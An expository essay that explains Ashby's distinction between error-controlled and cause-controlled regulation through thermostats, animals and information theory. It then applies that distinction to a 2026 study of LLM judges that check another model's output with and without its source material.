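# Ashby's error-controlled and cause-controlled regulation, applied to AI oversight

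## The water bath and the cow: Ashby's two kinds of regulator

In cybernetics, regulation means keeping a quantity within acceptable limits while outside events disturb it. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, and a mammal's body regulates the temperature of its blood. W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972), a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, distinguished two kinds of regulator by the source of their information. An error-controlled regulator, which engineers call feedback, acts only once the quantity has begun to go wrong. A cause-controlled regulator, or feedforward, detects the disturbance itself and acts before the quantity changes. Ashby argued that error control is inherently imperfect, while cause control can be perfect, at least in principle. People who oversee AI systems face a similar choice, since they can look for the causes of failure before a model does harm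 or correct failures after they appear.

Ashby came to the subject through medicine. The University of Illinois Archives' *W. Ross Ashby* traces his interest to a private journal on the organisation of the nervous system, which he began in 1928 to relax from everyday work. He was director of research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester, when he published *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The book requires no mathematics beyond elementary algebra, and many of its examples are animals.

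### The parts of the scheme

Ashby's account begins with the essential variable (E), a quantity that must stay within set limits if an organism is to live or a plant is to run. The acceptable states of E form the goal set, which he wrote η. The theory of regulation doesn't determine η, which might require a cat to stay dry or a fish to stay wet, so someone or something has to fix it before regulation starts. A disturbance (D) is anything that threatens to push E out of η. The environment (T) turns disturbances into outcomes for E, and the regulator has to work with the environment as it is. The regulator (R) acts on T to keep E in η.

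A laboratory water bath shows the parts. E is the water's temperature, and η might be the range from 36 to 37°C. The disturbances include a cold draught, a dash of cold water and a cold flask lowered into the bath. T is the water with its physical properties, and R is the thermostat with its heater.

Suppose a buyer tests two baths for a day against similar disturbances and compares the temperature records. The better bath has the flat record, which contains no trace of the day's disturbances. Similarly, a person in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn cannot tell whether it is hot outside. Ashby described this using variety, the number of distinguishable states that something can take. Disturbances have variety, and Ashby judged a regulator by how well it stops that variety from reaching E.

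### Two routes for information

To block a disturbance, R needs information about it, which can arrive by more than one route. When a cat approaches, a mouse may see or hear it and get down its hole before the claws strike. If it does, the threat and the response act on T together, and the mouse survives. In Ashby's diagram, the information here goes straight from D to R. This works only if R finishes its work before T begins to determine the outcome. Ashby saw several features of nature and commerce as ways of gaining time, including the myelin sheath that speeds up a nerve fibre, the sense of smell, and the cable that warns a port of a ship with a perishable cargo.

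The thermostat in the water bath has no such warning. Someone may be crossing the laboratory with a cold flask, but nothing in the apparatus responds to that person. The thermostat receives its first information when the temperature of the water drops. The same holds for a patch of sunlight moving towards the bath or a door that somebody has left open. Here the information takes the long way round:

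D → T → E → R

R receives only the information about the disturbance that passes through both the environment and the essential variable. A fall of half a degree may come from a flask or a draught, and the thermostat cannot distinguish between them. Ashby also gave a physiological example. People who live at high altitude develop more red blood cells in response to a shortage of oxygen in their tissues. Their bodies have no information about the decision to move up a mountain.

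Regulation is error-controlled when R detects D only through D's effect on the outcome, and cause-controlled when R senses D directly and acts before the outcome changes.

### The law of requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits how much either kind of regulator can achieve. He introduced it as a game played on a table of outcomes. Player D chooses a row, then player R, knowing the row, chooses a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome, and R wins if the outcome is in the goal set.

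Ashby required that no outcome appear twice in the same column of the table, which means that for any fixed response, different disturbances give different outcomes. This rules out the easy games, in which R could succeed by making the same move every time.

The law follows by counting. Take any single outcome. Under a given response, at most one disturbance can lead to it. With three responses, then, at most three disturbances can end in that outcome. If there are nine disturbances and three responses, R cannot squeeze the outcomes into fewer than three. In general the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With variety measured in logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

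V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

A small example has three disturbances, d = 0, 1 or 2, and three responses, r = 0, 1 or 2. The outcome is e = (d − r) mod 3, the remainder when d − r is divided by 3, so −1 counts as 2 and −2 counts as 1. The goal is e = 0.

| | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| d = 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| d = 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each column contains each outcome once, so the condition holds. D and R both have a variety of log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, so the lower bound on V(E) is zero bits, which means a single outcome. A regulator that receives d directly can reach that bound by setting r = d, which makes the outcome 0 every time. Removing the response r = 2 raises the bound to log₂ 3 − log₂ 2, about 0.58 bits. The two remaining responses can keep the outcome at 0 for two of the disturbances, but the third produces a different outcome whatever R does.

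A regulator can meet the law's minimum and still fail. One that receives d but sets r = 2d mod 3 uses all three responses and still produces all three outcomes, because it pairs the responses with the wrong disturbances. The system must also have the right action for each disturbance, a requirement that *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) lists separately as the law of requisite knowledge.

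Ashby noted that his result concerns the possible arrangements of a rectangular table, so no new device or material could overturn it. He also allowed for environments that absorb some variety on their own, as a tortoise's shell reduces many kinds of blow to much the same small effect. If each outcome can occur up to k times in a column, the bound loosens to V(E) ≥ V(D) − log k − V(R).

Ashby's law closely resembles a theorem in information theory. Claude Shannon, who founded the field, had proved that a correction channel can remove only as much noise from a message as the channel's capacity allows. Ashby noticed the resemblance after he had found his law, and he worked it out in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, a paper included in a 1991 collection after his death. Disturbance corresponds to noise, and the regulator to the correction channel.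 A regulator that receives little information can therefore remove little disturbance, however many responses it has.

### Why error control cannot be perfect

In the game so far, R knows the row before it moves. The thermostat acts without that information, so Ashby changed the rules to make R's move, after D has chosen, depend on the outcome alone. He stated that under this rule the variety of the outcomes will be as large as the variety of the disturbances, however R is built. He called this easy to show and left out the formal proof. The argument below is a reconstruction from his conditions.

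Suppose that two different disturbances, d₁ and d₂, end in the same outcome e. R's response depends only on e, so R makes the same response r in both cases. The column for r then contains e in both the d₁ row and the d₂ row, which violates the condition on the table. Different disturbances must therefore end in different outcomes, so V(E) cannot be smaller than V(D).

V(R) no longer appears in the bound. Under this strict form of error control, a regulator with a thousand responses does no better than a regulator with one, whereas under cause control every extra response can help reduce the variety of outcomes.

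In the mod 3 table, for example, suppose the rule is r = e, so that R matches its response to the size of the error. The outcome must then satisfy e = (d − e) mod 3.

| Disturbance | Outcome and response that fit together | In the goal set? |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | e = 0, r = 0 | yes |
| d = 1 | e = 2, r = 2 | no |
| d = 2 | e = 1, r = 1 | no |

Three disturbances give three outcomes, and R meets the goal only when d = 0, when doing nothing would also have worked. Other rules can do worse. With r = 2e mod 3, no outcome is consistent with d = 1, so the system never settles. The proof assumes that the system settles on an outcome and response that are consistent with each other.

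Ashby offered a less formal argument in place of the proof, and it explains more. R gets its information about the disturbance through E. If R holds E steady, E no longer varies with the disturbance, so it no longer carries the information R needs to regulate it. Ashby concluded that "any success by R can at best be partial."

Suppose the outcome and the response update in turn, starting with d = 1 and r = 0, which gives e = 1. R copies this error and sets r = 1, and the error drops to 0. R then copies the new error and sets r back to 0, which withdraws the response that was working, so the error returns. The error alternates between 0 and 1 for as long as the disturbance lasts.

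An engineer would rightly object that real controllers can have memory. Suppose R keeps its previous response and adds the latest error to it. With d = 1, the response goes from 0 to 1, the error goes to 0, and the response then stays at 1 because there is nothing more to add. This is a toy version of integral control, in which the controller acts on the accumulated error. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) describes integral control as historically the clearest success of regulation theory and places it under a wider result, the internal model principle. For a large class of linear systems, exact regulation by feedback requires the controller to contain a model of the outside signals it has to deal with. A constant disturbance is the simplest such signal, and an accumulated total is enough to model it.

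So feedback can bring an error to exactly zero and hold it there, provided the disturbance follows a pattern that the controller contains. That limits what "cannot be perfect" may mean, but it does not refute Ashby, because the regulator with memory still could not make its first correction until an error had occurred. If the disturbance then moves from 1 to 2, another error appears before the response catches up. The error at each moment equals the change in the disturbance since the moment before. The errors therefore soon stop if the disturbance stays constant, but continue if it changes unpredictably at every step.

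Roger Conant, an information engineer at the University of Illinois who later wrote with Ashby, used information theory to reach a similar conclusion. His *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes* (1969) described error-controlled regulators as coding devices that exploit constraints in the sequence of inputs. A constraint here is any regularity that makes the next disturbance partly predictable from earlier ones, so an error-controlled regulator has nothing to exploit when the disturbances have no regularity.

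### When harm comes in degrees

Thermostats still work despite this, and Ashby explained why. The strict argument treats every departure from the target as a failure, but in many systems the states of E lie along a scale from good to bad. A land animal, for example, passes through many stages of dehydration before it dies of thirst. If thirst drives it to water halfway along that scale, regulation has saved its life, even though the animal became partly dehydrated.

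When the goal is a range, small errors within it do no harm and can give R the information it needs to prevent large ones. In the water bath, the temperature might fall from 36.8 to 36.4°C when the flask goes in, and the heater comes on. The regulation is imperfect because the temperature moved, but the water stayed between 36 and 37°C. The bath needs a sensor fine enough to detect a deviation well inside the limits and a heater strong enough to reverse it before the water reaches them.

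Ashby thought this case so common and important that he devoted the rest of the 1956 book to error-controlled regulators. He remarked that the cause-controlled cases were essentially simpler and needed less attention.

The reasoning fails when the essential variable does not change by degrees. For the mouse, the first information to arrive through the essential variable is the cat's strike, when the mouse can do little about it. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* makes the same point about living bodies in general, that the counteraction may come only after the deviation has done irreversible damage. Memory does not solve this problem. The accumulating regulator in the mod 3 example needed only one error to find the right response, but if that error is fatal, there is no next step in which to apply it. Against such disturbances, a regulator has to act on the cause or rely on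 some passive protection, such as a shell.

### The cow in cold air

The 1956 book has a chapter called "The Error-Controlled Regulator", but the term "cause-controlled" does not appear in its chapters on regulation or its index. The closest they come is a short passage on shivering. A fall in body temperature can trigger shivering, and so can the sight of things that will bring cold, before the body cools. Ashby labelled the first "error-control, from E" and the second "control from D". The muscles do the same thing in both cases, so the two differ in where the information comes from.

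Conant used the names error-controlled and cause-controlled in 1969, and they appeared again in Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. Its short third section contains the best-known illustration of the distinction. A cow keeps its blood at a steady temperature, and its brain contains an error-controlled centre that makes the muscles and liver produce more heat when the blood cools. If the cow had only that centre, its blood would have to cool before its body responded. But if someone places a sensitive temperature recorder in the brain and drives ice-cold air past the animal, the recorded temperature rises without falling first. Nerves in the skin have registered the cold air, and the body has begun to make heat before the blood has lost any, so the error-controlled reflex serves only as a reserve.

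Conant and Ashby gave no source for the observation, and the argument does not depend on it. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, a statistical form of variety that is zero when the outcome never changes. They wrote that error control cannot bring this entropy to zero, because the regulator needs some remaining variation to work on, but that cause control can in principle. They called regulation by error "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method" and held that the higher animals have evolved steadily towards using information about causes.

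The paper is better known for the claim in its title, which has held up less well. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof covers only good regulators that are not needlessly complex. The comparison of error control with cause control comes before the theorem and does not depend on it.

Conant and Ashby's description of error-controlled regulation as "demonstrably inferior" is harsher than anything in Ashby's 1956 chapter on the subject. It is true in the sense they meant, which is that the best possible cause-controlled regulator beats the best possible error-controlled one. An actual cause-controlled regulator may still do worse than an actual thermostat, because it must be able to sense every disturbance that matters and have the right response ready for each.

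## The heated room: when anticipation fails and feedback does better

A heated room shows how a cause-controlled regulator can do worse than a thermostat. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001), in *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, add an outdoor temperature sensor to an ordinary thermostat, which measures the air indoors. When the outdoor temperature drops, the new sensor's signal starts the heating before the cold has come through the walls. But suppose someone in the room has just switched on the oven, which gives off more than enough heat to make up for the cold. The outdoor sensor cannot detect the oven, so the heating comes on anyway and the room overheats.

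An indoor thermostat would have left the heating off. It measures only the combined effect of the weather and the oven on the room's temperature, but that is all the heating has to correct.

Heylighen and Joslyn concluded that feedforward could be free of error "in principle, but not in practice", because the variety of possible disturbances has no limit and no sensor can give complete information about their future effects. In a good system the mistakes may be few, but they accumulate and eventually destroy it unless feedback corrects them.

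The claim about accumulation holds better for some systems than for others. A room loses surplus warmth through its walls, so yesterday's overheating has gone by today. In a water tank, though, errors add up. If a controller matches the inflow to a metered outflow and the meter reads one litre a minute too low, the tank loses 1,440 litres a day, and only measuring the level will reveal the loss.

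Heylighen and Joslyn still saw a need for anticipation when a disturbance is too sudden or fast for feedback, like the cat's strike at the mouse. Their example is a person who sees someone pointing a gun and needs to move before the bullet hits.

### Buffering, and the cost of not knowing what to do

Heylighen and Joslyn listed a third method of regulation, buffering, which absorbs disturbances passively. The walls of the room are a buffer, as are a car's shock absorbers and a reservoir that evens out rainfall. Buffering needs no information, but it can only damp fluctuations. The walls alone cannot keep the room warmer than the average temperature outside, however thick they are.

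Because of buffering, a regulator can succeed with less variety than the disturbances it faces, contrary to a common version of Ashby's law. Heylighen and Joslyn give an example in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in Principia Cybernetica, an online encyclopedia of cybernetics. A bacterium has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

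The systems theorist Arvid Aulin put buffering and ignorance into one formula:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

H stands for entropy, the probabilistic form of variety, here in bits. Eight equally likely disturbances have an entropy of 3 bits.

- H(E) is the variety left in the essential variable.
- H(D) is the variety of the disturbances.
- H(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses.
- H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. Heylighen and Joslyn read it as the regulator's ignorance about what to do.
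- K is the variety that buffering absorbs.

With 3 bits of disturbance, 2 bits of response and no buffering, a regulator that has a definite response to every disturbance leaves at least 3 − 2 = 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome, equivalent to two equally likely outcomes. If it chooses at random between two responses for half of the disturbances, it adds half a bit of ignorance on average, and the minimum rises to 1.5 bits. With complete ignorance, H(R|D) equals H(R), so the two terms cancel and the minimum is the full 3 bits.

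The formula also applies to the oven. If it is cold outside half of the time and the oven is on half of the time, independently, there are 2 bits of disturbance. Heating that responds only to the outdoor sensor has 1 bit of response, so at least 1 bit of the disturbance reaches the room temperature, even if the heating cancels the cold exactly.

Heylighen and Joslyn credited Aulin with adding the ignorance term, which they thought Ashby had left implicit. In fact Ashby derived it in 1956, in a section that he told readers they could skip, and he added K in the next. The derivation is short. The joint uncertainty of D and R is the same whichever of them comes first:

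H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R)

For any fixed response, the outcomes retain all the variety of the disturbances except what buffering absorbs, so H(D|R) is at most H(E|R) + K. Knowing the response cannot increase the uncertainty about the outcome, so H(E|R) is at most H(E). Substituting both bounds gives the formula.

H(R|D) = 0 means only that the regulator always gives the same response to the same disturbance, so Heylighen and Joslyn overstated it when they called it complete knowledge. A heating system that always switches off when the weather turns cold also has H(R|D) = 0.

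### Powers's objection

William Powers developed perceptual control theory (PCT), which explains behaviour as the work of feedback loops that control what an organism perceives. In *Underpinnings of PCT; Systems Theory and PCT*, Powers (1994) credited one of Ashby's books with showing him how to apply feedback to behaviour on a grand scale, but he objected to Ashby's whole way of setting up the problem. He thought that Ashby was wrong to treat behaviour as if it came in "little either-or packages", and that Ashby's drive for generality rested on a "sketchy understanding of control systems".

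In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) blamed four blunders for delaying the revolution in psychology that cybernetics had seemed to promise. One was misidentifying the signals and functions in the standard diagram of a control system when applying it.

In January 1993 he also described an experiment relevant to the choice between cause control and error control. His account is in IAPCT's *Objections to PCT Answered*, a collection of mailing-list posts. A person moves a handle to hold a cursor steady while a computer pushes it about. In one condition the person sees the cursor but not the disturbance, which is error control. In the other, the screen shows the exact size of the disturbance but hides the cursor, so the person has to work out where to put the handle. Even after a lot of practice, the typical error in the second condition was about ten times as large as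 in the first.

Powers also showed people the disturbance and the cursor together. Most did no better than with the cursor alone, and those who tried to use the extra information did worse until they started ignoring it.

These reports are informal and don't give the number of participants. The subjects were also people, who can judge only roughly how far a handle moves a cursor they can't see, so we can learn little from the reports about the best possible cause-controlled regulator. But they do show that full information about a disturbance is of little use to a regulator with a poor model of its own effects.

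### Ten degrees of cold

We can measure the difference in the heated room. Suppose a cold spell would lower the room's temperature by 10 degrees if the heating did not change. The heating already runs at a moderate level, so it can go down as well as up.

A feedback controller changes the heating in proportion to the error, and the gain is the constant of proportionality. With a gain of 99, an error of e degrees produces enough heating to warm the room by 99e degrees. If the room would be 10 degrees too cold without this correction, the remaining error satisfies e = 10 − 99e, so e = 10/(1 + 99) = 0.1 degrees.

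An outdoor sensor with a perfect model of the room would leave no error. If the model underestimates the effect of the cold by 5 per cent, the heating supplies 9.5 degrees and the room ends up 0.5 degrees too cold. When both methods work together, feedback divides the remaining 0.5 degrees by 100, which leaves 0.005. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Design* gives the general rule, which for a steady disturbance comes to:

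error = disturbance × model error / (1 + gain)

The anticipatory rule can counter only the disturbances that its sensor registers. The second column of the table adds an oven that warms the room by 12 degrees.

| Final error in degrees | Cold spell only | Cold spell and oven |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | −10 | +2 |
| Anticipation, 5% model error | −0.5 | +11.5 |
| Feedback, gain 99 | −0.1 | +0.02 |
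| Both | −0.005 | +0.115 |

With the oven on, anticipation alone is much worse than no regulation, because it cancels a cold spell that the oven has already made up for. Combining it with feedback still leaves a larger error than the thermostat alone would. But feedback limits the harm to about a tenth of a degree, which is small compared with the improvement anticipation brings on days without the oven.

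*Feedforward Design* explains why anticipation is more sensitive to error than feedback. Anticipation subtracts one large quantity from another that should equal it, so any mismatch goes straight into the result. Feedback multiplies the disturbance by a small number, which stays small even if it is slightly wrong. If the gain were 5 per cent lower than intended, the error would rise only from 0.1 to about 0.105 degrees.

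The same arithmetic shows where Powers and Ashby differ. Cold spells of 10, 20 and 30 degrees leave the thermostat with errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 degrees. Three disturbances still produce three outcomes, as Ashby's strict argument requires, so the regulator has not reduced variety, even though it has removed 99 per cent of each disturbance. Principia Cybernetica's *Powers' Definition of Control* similarly observes that Powers' scheme has no sharp distinctions between cases of control, only larger and smaller values.

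Powers was right that the strict count is a poor guide to how well a thermostat works. He was less fair to Ashby, who had allowed for harm that varies in severity. If the goal set includes every temperature within half a degree of the target, all three errors are acceptable on Ashby's terms too.

### Delay and accumulated error

A higher gain leaves a smaller error, but delay limits the gain a controller can use. Suppose the heating responds to the temperature a minute ago, and a cold spell makes the room 10 degrees too cold. With a gain of 2, the controller adds 20 degrees of heating, and the room becomes 10 degrees too hot. The controller then switches to 20 degrees of cooling, which adds to the cold spell and makes the room 30 degrees too cold. A minute later it is 50 degrees too hot. In this simple model, any gain above 1 makes the swings grow. *Feedforward Design* notes that feedback,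 unlike feedforward, carries this risk of instability.

In an October 1992 post in the IAPCT collection, Powers accused Ashby of helping to start the myth that feedback is too slow for much behaviour. He pointed out that engineers can stabilise a loop with a delay by slowing its response. In the example, suppose the heating moves each minute only a hundredth of the way towards the setting calculated with a gain of 99. That setting is 990 degrees at first, so the heating supplies 9.9. The error falls to 0.1, the new setting is 99 × 0.1 = 9.9, and the heating stays where it is. The room settles after a single delay, as Powers said a well-designed loop could.

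The same controller performs badly when disturbances change quickly. If 10 degrees of cold and 10 degrees of warmth alternate every minute, it always corrects for the previous disturbance. It supplies 9.9 degrees of heat just as the warmth arrives, so the error is 19.9 degrees, almost twice what it would be with no controller.

Anticipation can also fail when the controller's action takes effect too slowly. If the cold takes an hour to come through the walls and the radiators take ten minutes to warm the room, an outdoor sensor gives the radiators plenty of time to respond. But an oven heats the air almost at once, so the radiators could not cool down in time even with a sensor on the oven. *Feedforward Design* explains mathematically that perfect compensation requires inverting the process the controller acts through, and that inverting a delay requires prediction.

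Integral action removes the small error that ordinary feedback leaves behind, because even a tiny constant error keeps adding to the total that sets the heating. Suppose a steady disturbance would cool the room by 10 degrees. If the controller adds half of the current error to the heating each minute, the error falls from 10 degrees to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on towards zero. In the textbook's terms, integral action gives the loop a very large gain against slow disturbances, and the error, 10/(1 + gain), approaches zero as the gain grows.

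Ashby's one-step argument still holds with high gain or integral action, because in each example the room is 10 degrees too cold before the first correction takes effect. Feedback can make that first error brief, and in a real room, which cools gradually, it can also keep the error small.

Engineers often combine the two methods for this reason. *Feedforward Design* describes a boiler in which water circulates through heated pipes and a drum, where steam separates from the water and goes to a turbine. If the water level in the drum falls too low, the pipes may burn, and if it rises too high, water may damage the turbine. When the turbine takes more steam, the pressure drops and extra bubbles form, so the level rises at first even though the boiler is losing water. Feedback from the level alone would then reduce the water supply. The control system therefore matches water inflow to steam outflow,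 which is cause control, and uses feedback from the level to correct any remaining error.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

An anticipatory controller needs a model of the process, and a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby seems to extend this requirement to every regulator. They considered a system whose states occur with fixed probabilities and a regulator that responds to them. The state and the response together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby called a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes.

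Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two different ways. Both responses must lead to the same outcome. Otherwise the regulator could make the outcomes more predictable, and so lower their entropy, by favouring one response, which means it was not optimal. The regulator can therefore drop one of the two responses. Repeating this for every state leaves exactly one response to each. Conant and Ashby called this simplest optimal regulator a model of the system, because a fixed rule turns the system's states into the regulator's actions.

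That is a weak sense of "model". A list that pairs each state of a room with a heater setting would qualify, even though it cannot predict the weather. The measure of success is also weak, because a room that stays at exactly 5°C has the lowest possible entropy even though it is uncomfortably cold. The theorem does not favour cause control either. Conant and Ashby wrote that it applies to both kinds of regulator, although the resemblance between regulator and system is closer when both receive the disturbance directly.

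Before Virgo and colleagues pointed out the gap between the proof and the paper's title, Conant and Ashby had conceded it, and John Baez and John Wentworth had raised it in blog posts. Virgo and colleagues also noted that artificial life researchers have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model.

Virgo and colleagues proved a replacement theorem. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then treat each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the set. These beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives new input, so every good regulator has a model in this sense.

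But the model may be trivial, and it depends on the observer's interpretation as much as on the agent. A doorstop, which has only one internal state, satisfies the theorem with a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues therefore rejected the practical lesson Conant and Ashby drew from their result, that anyone designing a regulator must begin by building a model.

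## Language models as judges: an experiment based on Ashby's distinction

A user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. A second language model checked this reply three times without the passages and found nothing wrong. When the model also received the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Human annotators had already marked the reply as an error.

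Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), all at the company Hosho, use this case in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* to argue that a judge that sees only the output is an error-controlled regulator in Ashby's sense. A judge is a large language model (LLM) that checks another model's output and reports faults. The essential variable is the quality of the answer, the goal set is the set of acceptable answers, and a disturbance is whatever leads that model to a bad answer.

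They argue that a judge given only the reply about the house cannot tell whether it is correct. The reply is correct if the passages contain nothing about cost and wrong if they give prices, but the judge receives the same text in both cases, so it has no basis for giving different verdicts. A more capable judge may guess better from general knowledge, but it cannot recover information missing from its input.

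### Judging with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues gave the same judge the same prompt twice, once with the material that the output had to respect (such as a news article, retrieved passages or the user's instruction) and once without it. They call the judge "informed" when it has this material and "blind" when it does not. In one set of experiments, they compared the judge's verdicts with existing human labels from public datasets. In another, they gave the judge's reports to the model that had written the output, let it revise, and scored the revision automatically.

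The cleanest detection results come from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled according to whether a document supports them. Judges are scored on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims they flag and the share of supported claims they leave alone. Guessing scores 0.5. On 1,100 claims, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but scored hardly any better than it without the document.

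The document predictably helps, since the labels record whether that document supports the claim. On a set of news summaries, it helped by reducing false alarms. The blind judge flagged 93 per cent of the faulty sentences, but also 80 per cent of the correct ones. With the article, the judge flagged only 31 per cent of the correct sentences and slightly fewer of the faulty ones.

Seeing the source did not always help the judge much. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. On translations from English into German and Russian, the share of errors the judge found fell by 7 to 11 percentage points when it could see the original.

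### Acting on the reports

False accusations matter more once a system acts on them. Kumar and colleagues tested this on IFEval, a dataset of instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a required length or keyword. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, wrote 1,080 responses to instructions containing 1,664 constraints. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses, and each model then revised its own responses.

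For comparison, the models also revised in one condition with only an instruction to do so and no report, and in another with a perfect list of failed constraints from the checking program. In a further condition, the informed judge could only name constraints from a fixed list.

| Feedback to the model | Change in pass rate | Satisfied constraints broken |
|---|---|---|
| Blind judge | −0.145 | 331 |
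| No report, only "revise" | +0.025 | 56 |
| Informed judge, fixed list | +0.009 | 78 |
| Informed judge, free text | +0.038 | 64 |
| Perfect list of failures | +0.059 | 13 |

With the blind judge's reports, the models fixed 90 constraints, about as many as the 98 they fixed with no report. But they broke 331, almost six times as many as they broke with no report. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of those. It had not mentioned the other 146, which the models broke while editing something else.

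Each round of blind feedback did further damage. On a subset of 300 responses, three rounds lowered the pass rate from 0.851 to 0.731, then 0.706, then 0.683. With the informed judge, the pass rate rose by 0.048, 0.025 and 0.002.

This decline does not follow from Ashby's argument that error control is imperfect. A thermostat does not push the room further from its target with each correction unless delay makes it unstable. The blind judge caused action where none was needed, more like the outdoor sensor that turned on the heating in a room the oven had already warmed. Acting on less of its advice therefore helped, much as lowering the gain helps a controller whose sensor is wrong. When the models addressed only the judge's most severe complaint, the loss in one round shrank from 0.101 to 0.038.

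Kumar and colleagues also tested requisite variety by changing how many of the constraints the judge saw. The pass rate fell by 0.120 when the judge saw none, rose by 0.042 when it saw a random selection (63 per cent of them), and rose by 0.048 when it saw them all. A judge evidently needs to see many of the constraints, though perhaps not every one. But this is a loose test of Ashby's law, which concerns a regulator's range of responses and the variety of outcomes. The experiment instead varied the judge's information about the goal and measured the pass rate.

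A related experiment varied the form of the informed judge's report. A score from 1 to 5, which can carry at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, produced a gain of 0.036. Free text produced a gain of 0.059, the same as with no report on the same 300 responses. The perfect list produced the largest gain, 0.074, although it used fewer distinct reports than the other lists of faults. Beyond some minimum, the report's accuracy mattered more than how much information it could carry.

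Blind feedback also did harm when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the judge. It lowered the IFEval pass rate by 0.092, while informed feedback raised it by 0.071. Two repeats showed changes in the same directions.

### A thermostat without a set point

The blind judge on IFEval did not see the instruction, so it lacked both the goal and any information about causes. An ordinary thermostat at least has a set point. Conant and Ashby describe a hunter shooting at a pheasant, where a hit is the goal and the wind and the bird's angle are disturbances. The blind judge is closer to a hunter who has not been told what to shoot than to one who cannot feel the wind and so lacks information about a cause.

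Kumar and colleagues tried a less extreme version, in which the judge saw the user's request without any of its checkable constraints. This imitates a judge that reads the user's message but not the developer's separate instructions to the model. The judge's feedback still lowered the pass rate by 0.080, breaking 66 constraints and fixing 28. This result is a useful warning to anyone who builds such a system. However, the judge still lacked part of the goal, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of lacking the cause.

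Other results suggest that a precise goal can help a judge more than the source. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge of news summaries a correct reference summary in place of the article, its balanced accuracy was 0.552, no better than the blind judge's 0.565. They interpret this as a weakness of error control, but a news article has many acceptable summaries, and one example does little to define the limits of the goal set. In HaluEval, a dataset of questions with supporting passages, each question has one correct answer, and the judge scored 0.919 with that answer alone and 0.852 with the passage alone. Part of that advantage arises because a correct answer under review simply repeats the reference, but the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers when it had the reference.

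It is also doubtful that the informed judge is cause-controlled. It compares the source with an answer that already contains the error, much as a thermostat compares a temperature with its set point. If the outcome is instead defined as the final answer the user receives, a faulty draft is a disturbance that the informed judge can catch before the user sees it, but the blind judge also reads the draft before the user does. Under either definition, access to the source does not distinguish cause-controlled from error-controlled regulation.

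Checking what the assistant receives before it writes would be a clearer case of cause control. Kumar and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 500 HaluEval questions. Without supporting material, the models answered 32 and 45 per cent correctly. With the right passage they reached 93 and 95 per cent, and with a passage belonging to another question both fell to about 20 per cent. A regulator that detected the wrong passage could act before any error appeared. Kumar and colleagues tried to measure whether the material was adequate for each question, but their best-motivated measure had a correlation of about 0.17 with correct answers, below the minimum of 0.25 they had set.

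### The more realistic case

The HaluEval revision experiment comes closer to ordinary use than IFEval does. The blind judge saw the question and the answer, and lacked only the supporting passage. Kumar and colleagues also ran the experiment on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, where the blind judge saw the worked solution but not the problem. Llama 3.1 8B revised its own answers to 300 items from each dataset.

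| Change in share of correct answers | HaluEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No report, only "revise" | −0.030 | −0.193 |
| Blind Gemini | −0.037 | −0.037 |
| Blind Haiku | −0.073 | −0.037 |
| Informed Gemini | +0.013 | −0.020 |
| Informed Haiku | +0.157 | +0.057 |
| Perfect verdict | +0.047 | +0.030 |

On HaluEval, Gemini's blind feedback left the answers worse than before, but the result did not differ significantly from sending no report, so the revision itself may have caused the harm. Revision without a report had a much larger effect in arithmetic, where the instruction to revise led Llama to spoil 69 of 265 correct solutions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the model can reread an instruction to check a constraint but has nothing new to consult when it revises a finished calculation. They did not test this explanation.

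The two informed judges had the same access, but only Haiku produced a clear improvement. Its specific, mostly correct feedback helped even more than the perfect verdict, which on these datasets indicated only that an answer was wrong, without identifying the mistake.

### How much the theory predicted

Before running most of the experiments, Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions, each with a numerical threshold. They tested 81, and the results met the threshold for 32 and went in the predicted direction for 50. They recorded the predictions in a private repository with no independent timestamp, so outsiders cannot verify when they made them. They did report the failures in full. The replication with Haiku and the experiment with hidden constraints came later and are not included in these counts.

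The predictions that held were mostly broad, such as that informed judges detect more than blind judges and that acting on a blind judge's reports does harm. Those that applied information theory to individual questions mostly failed; for instance, the benefit of seeing the source did not grow with the estimated uncertainty about the answer. Kumar and colleagues concede that the findings rest on the measurements and that nobody should credit Ashby's framework for them.

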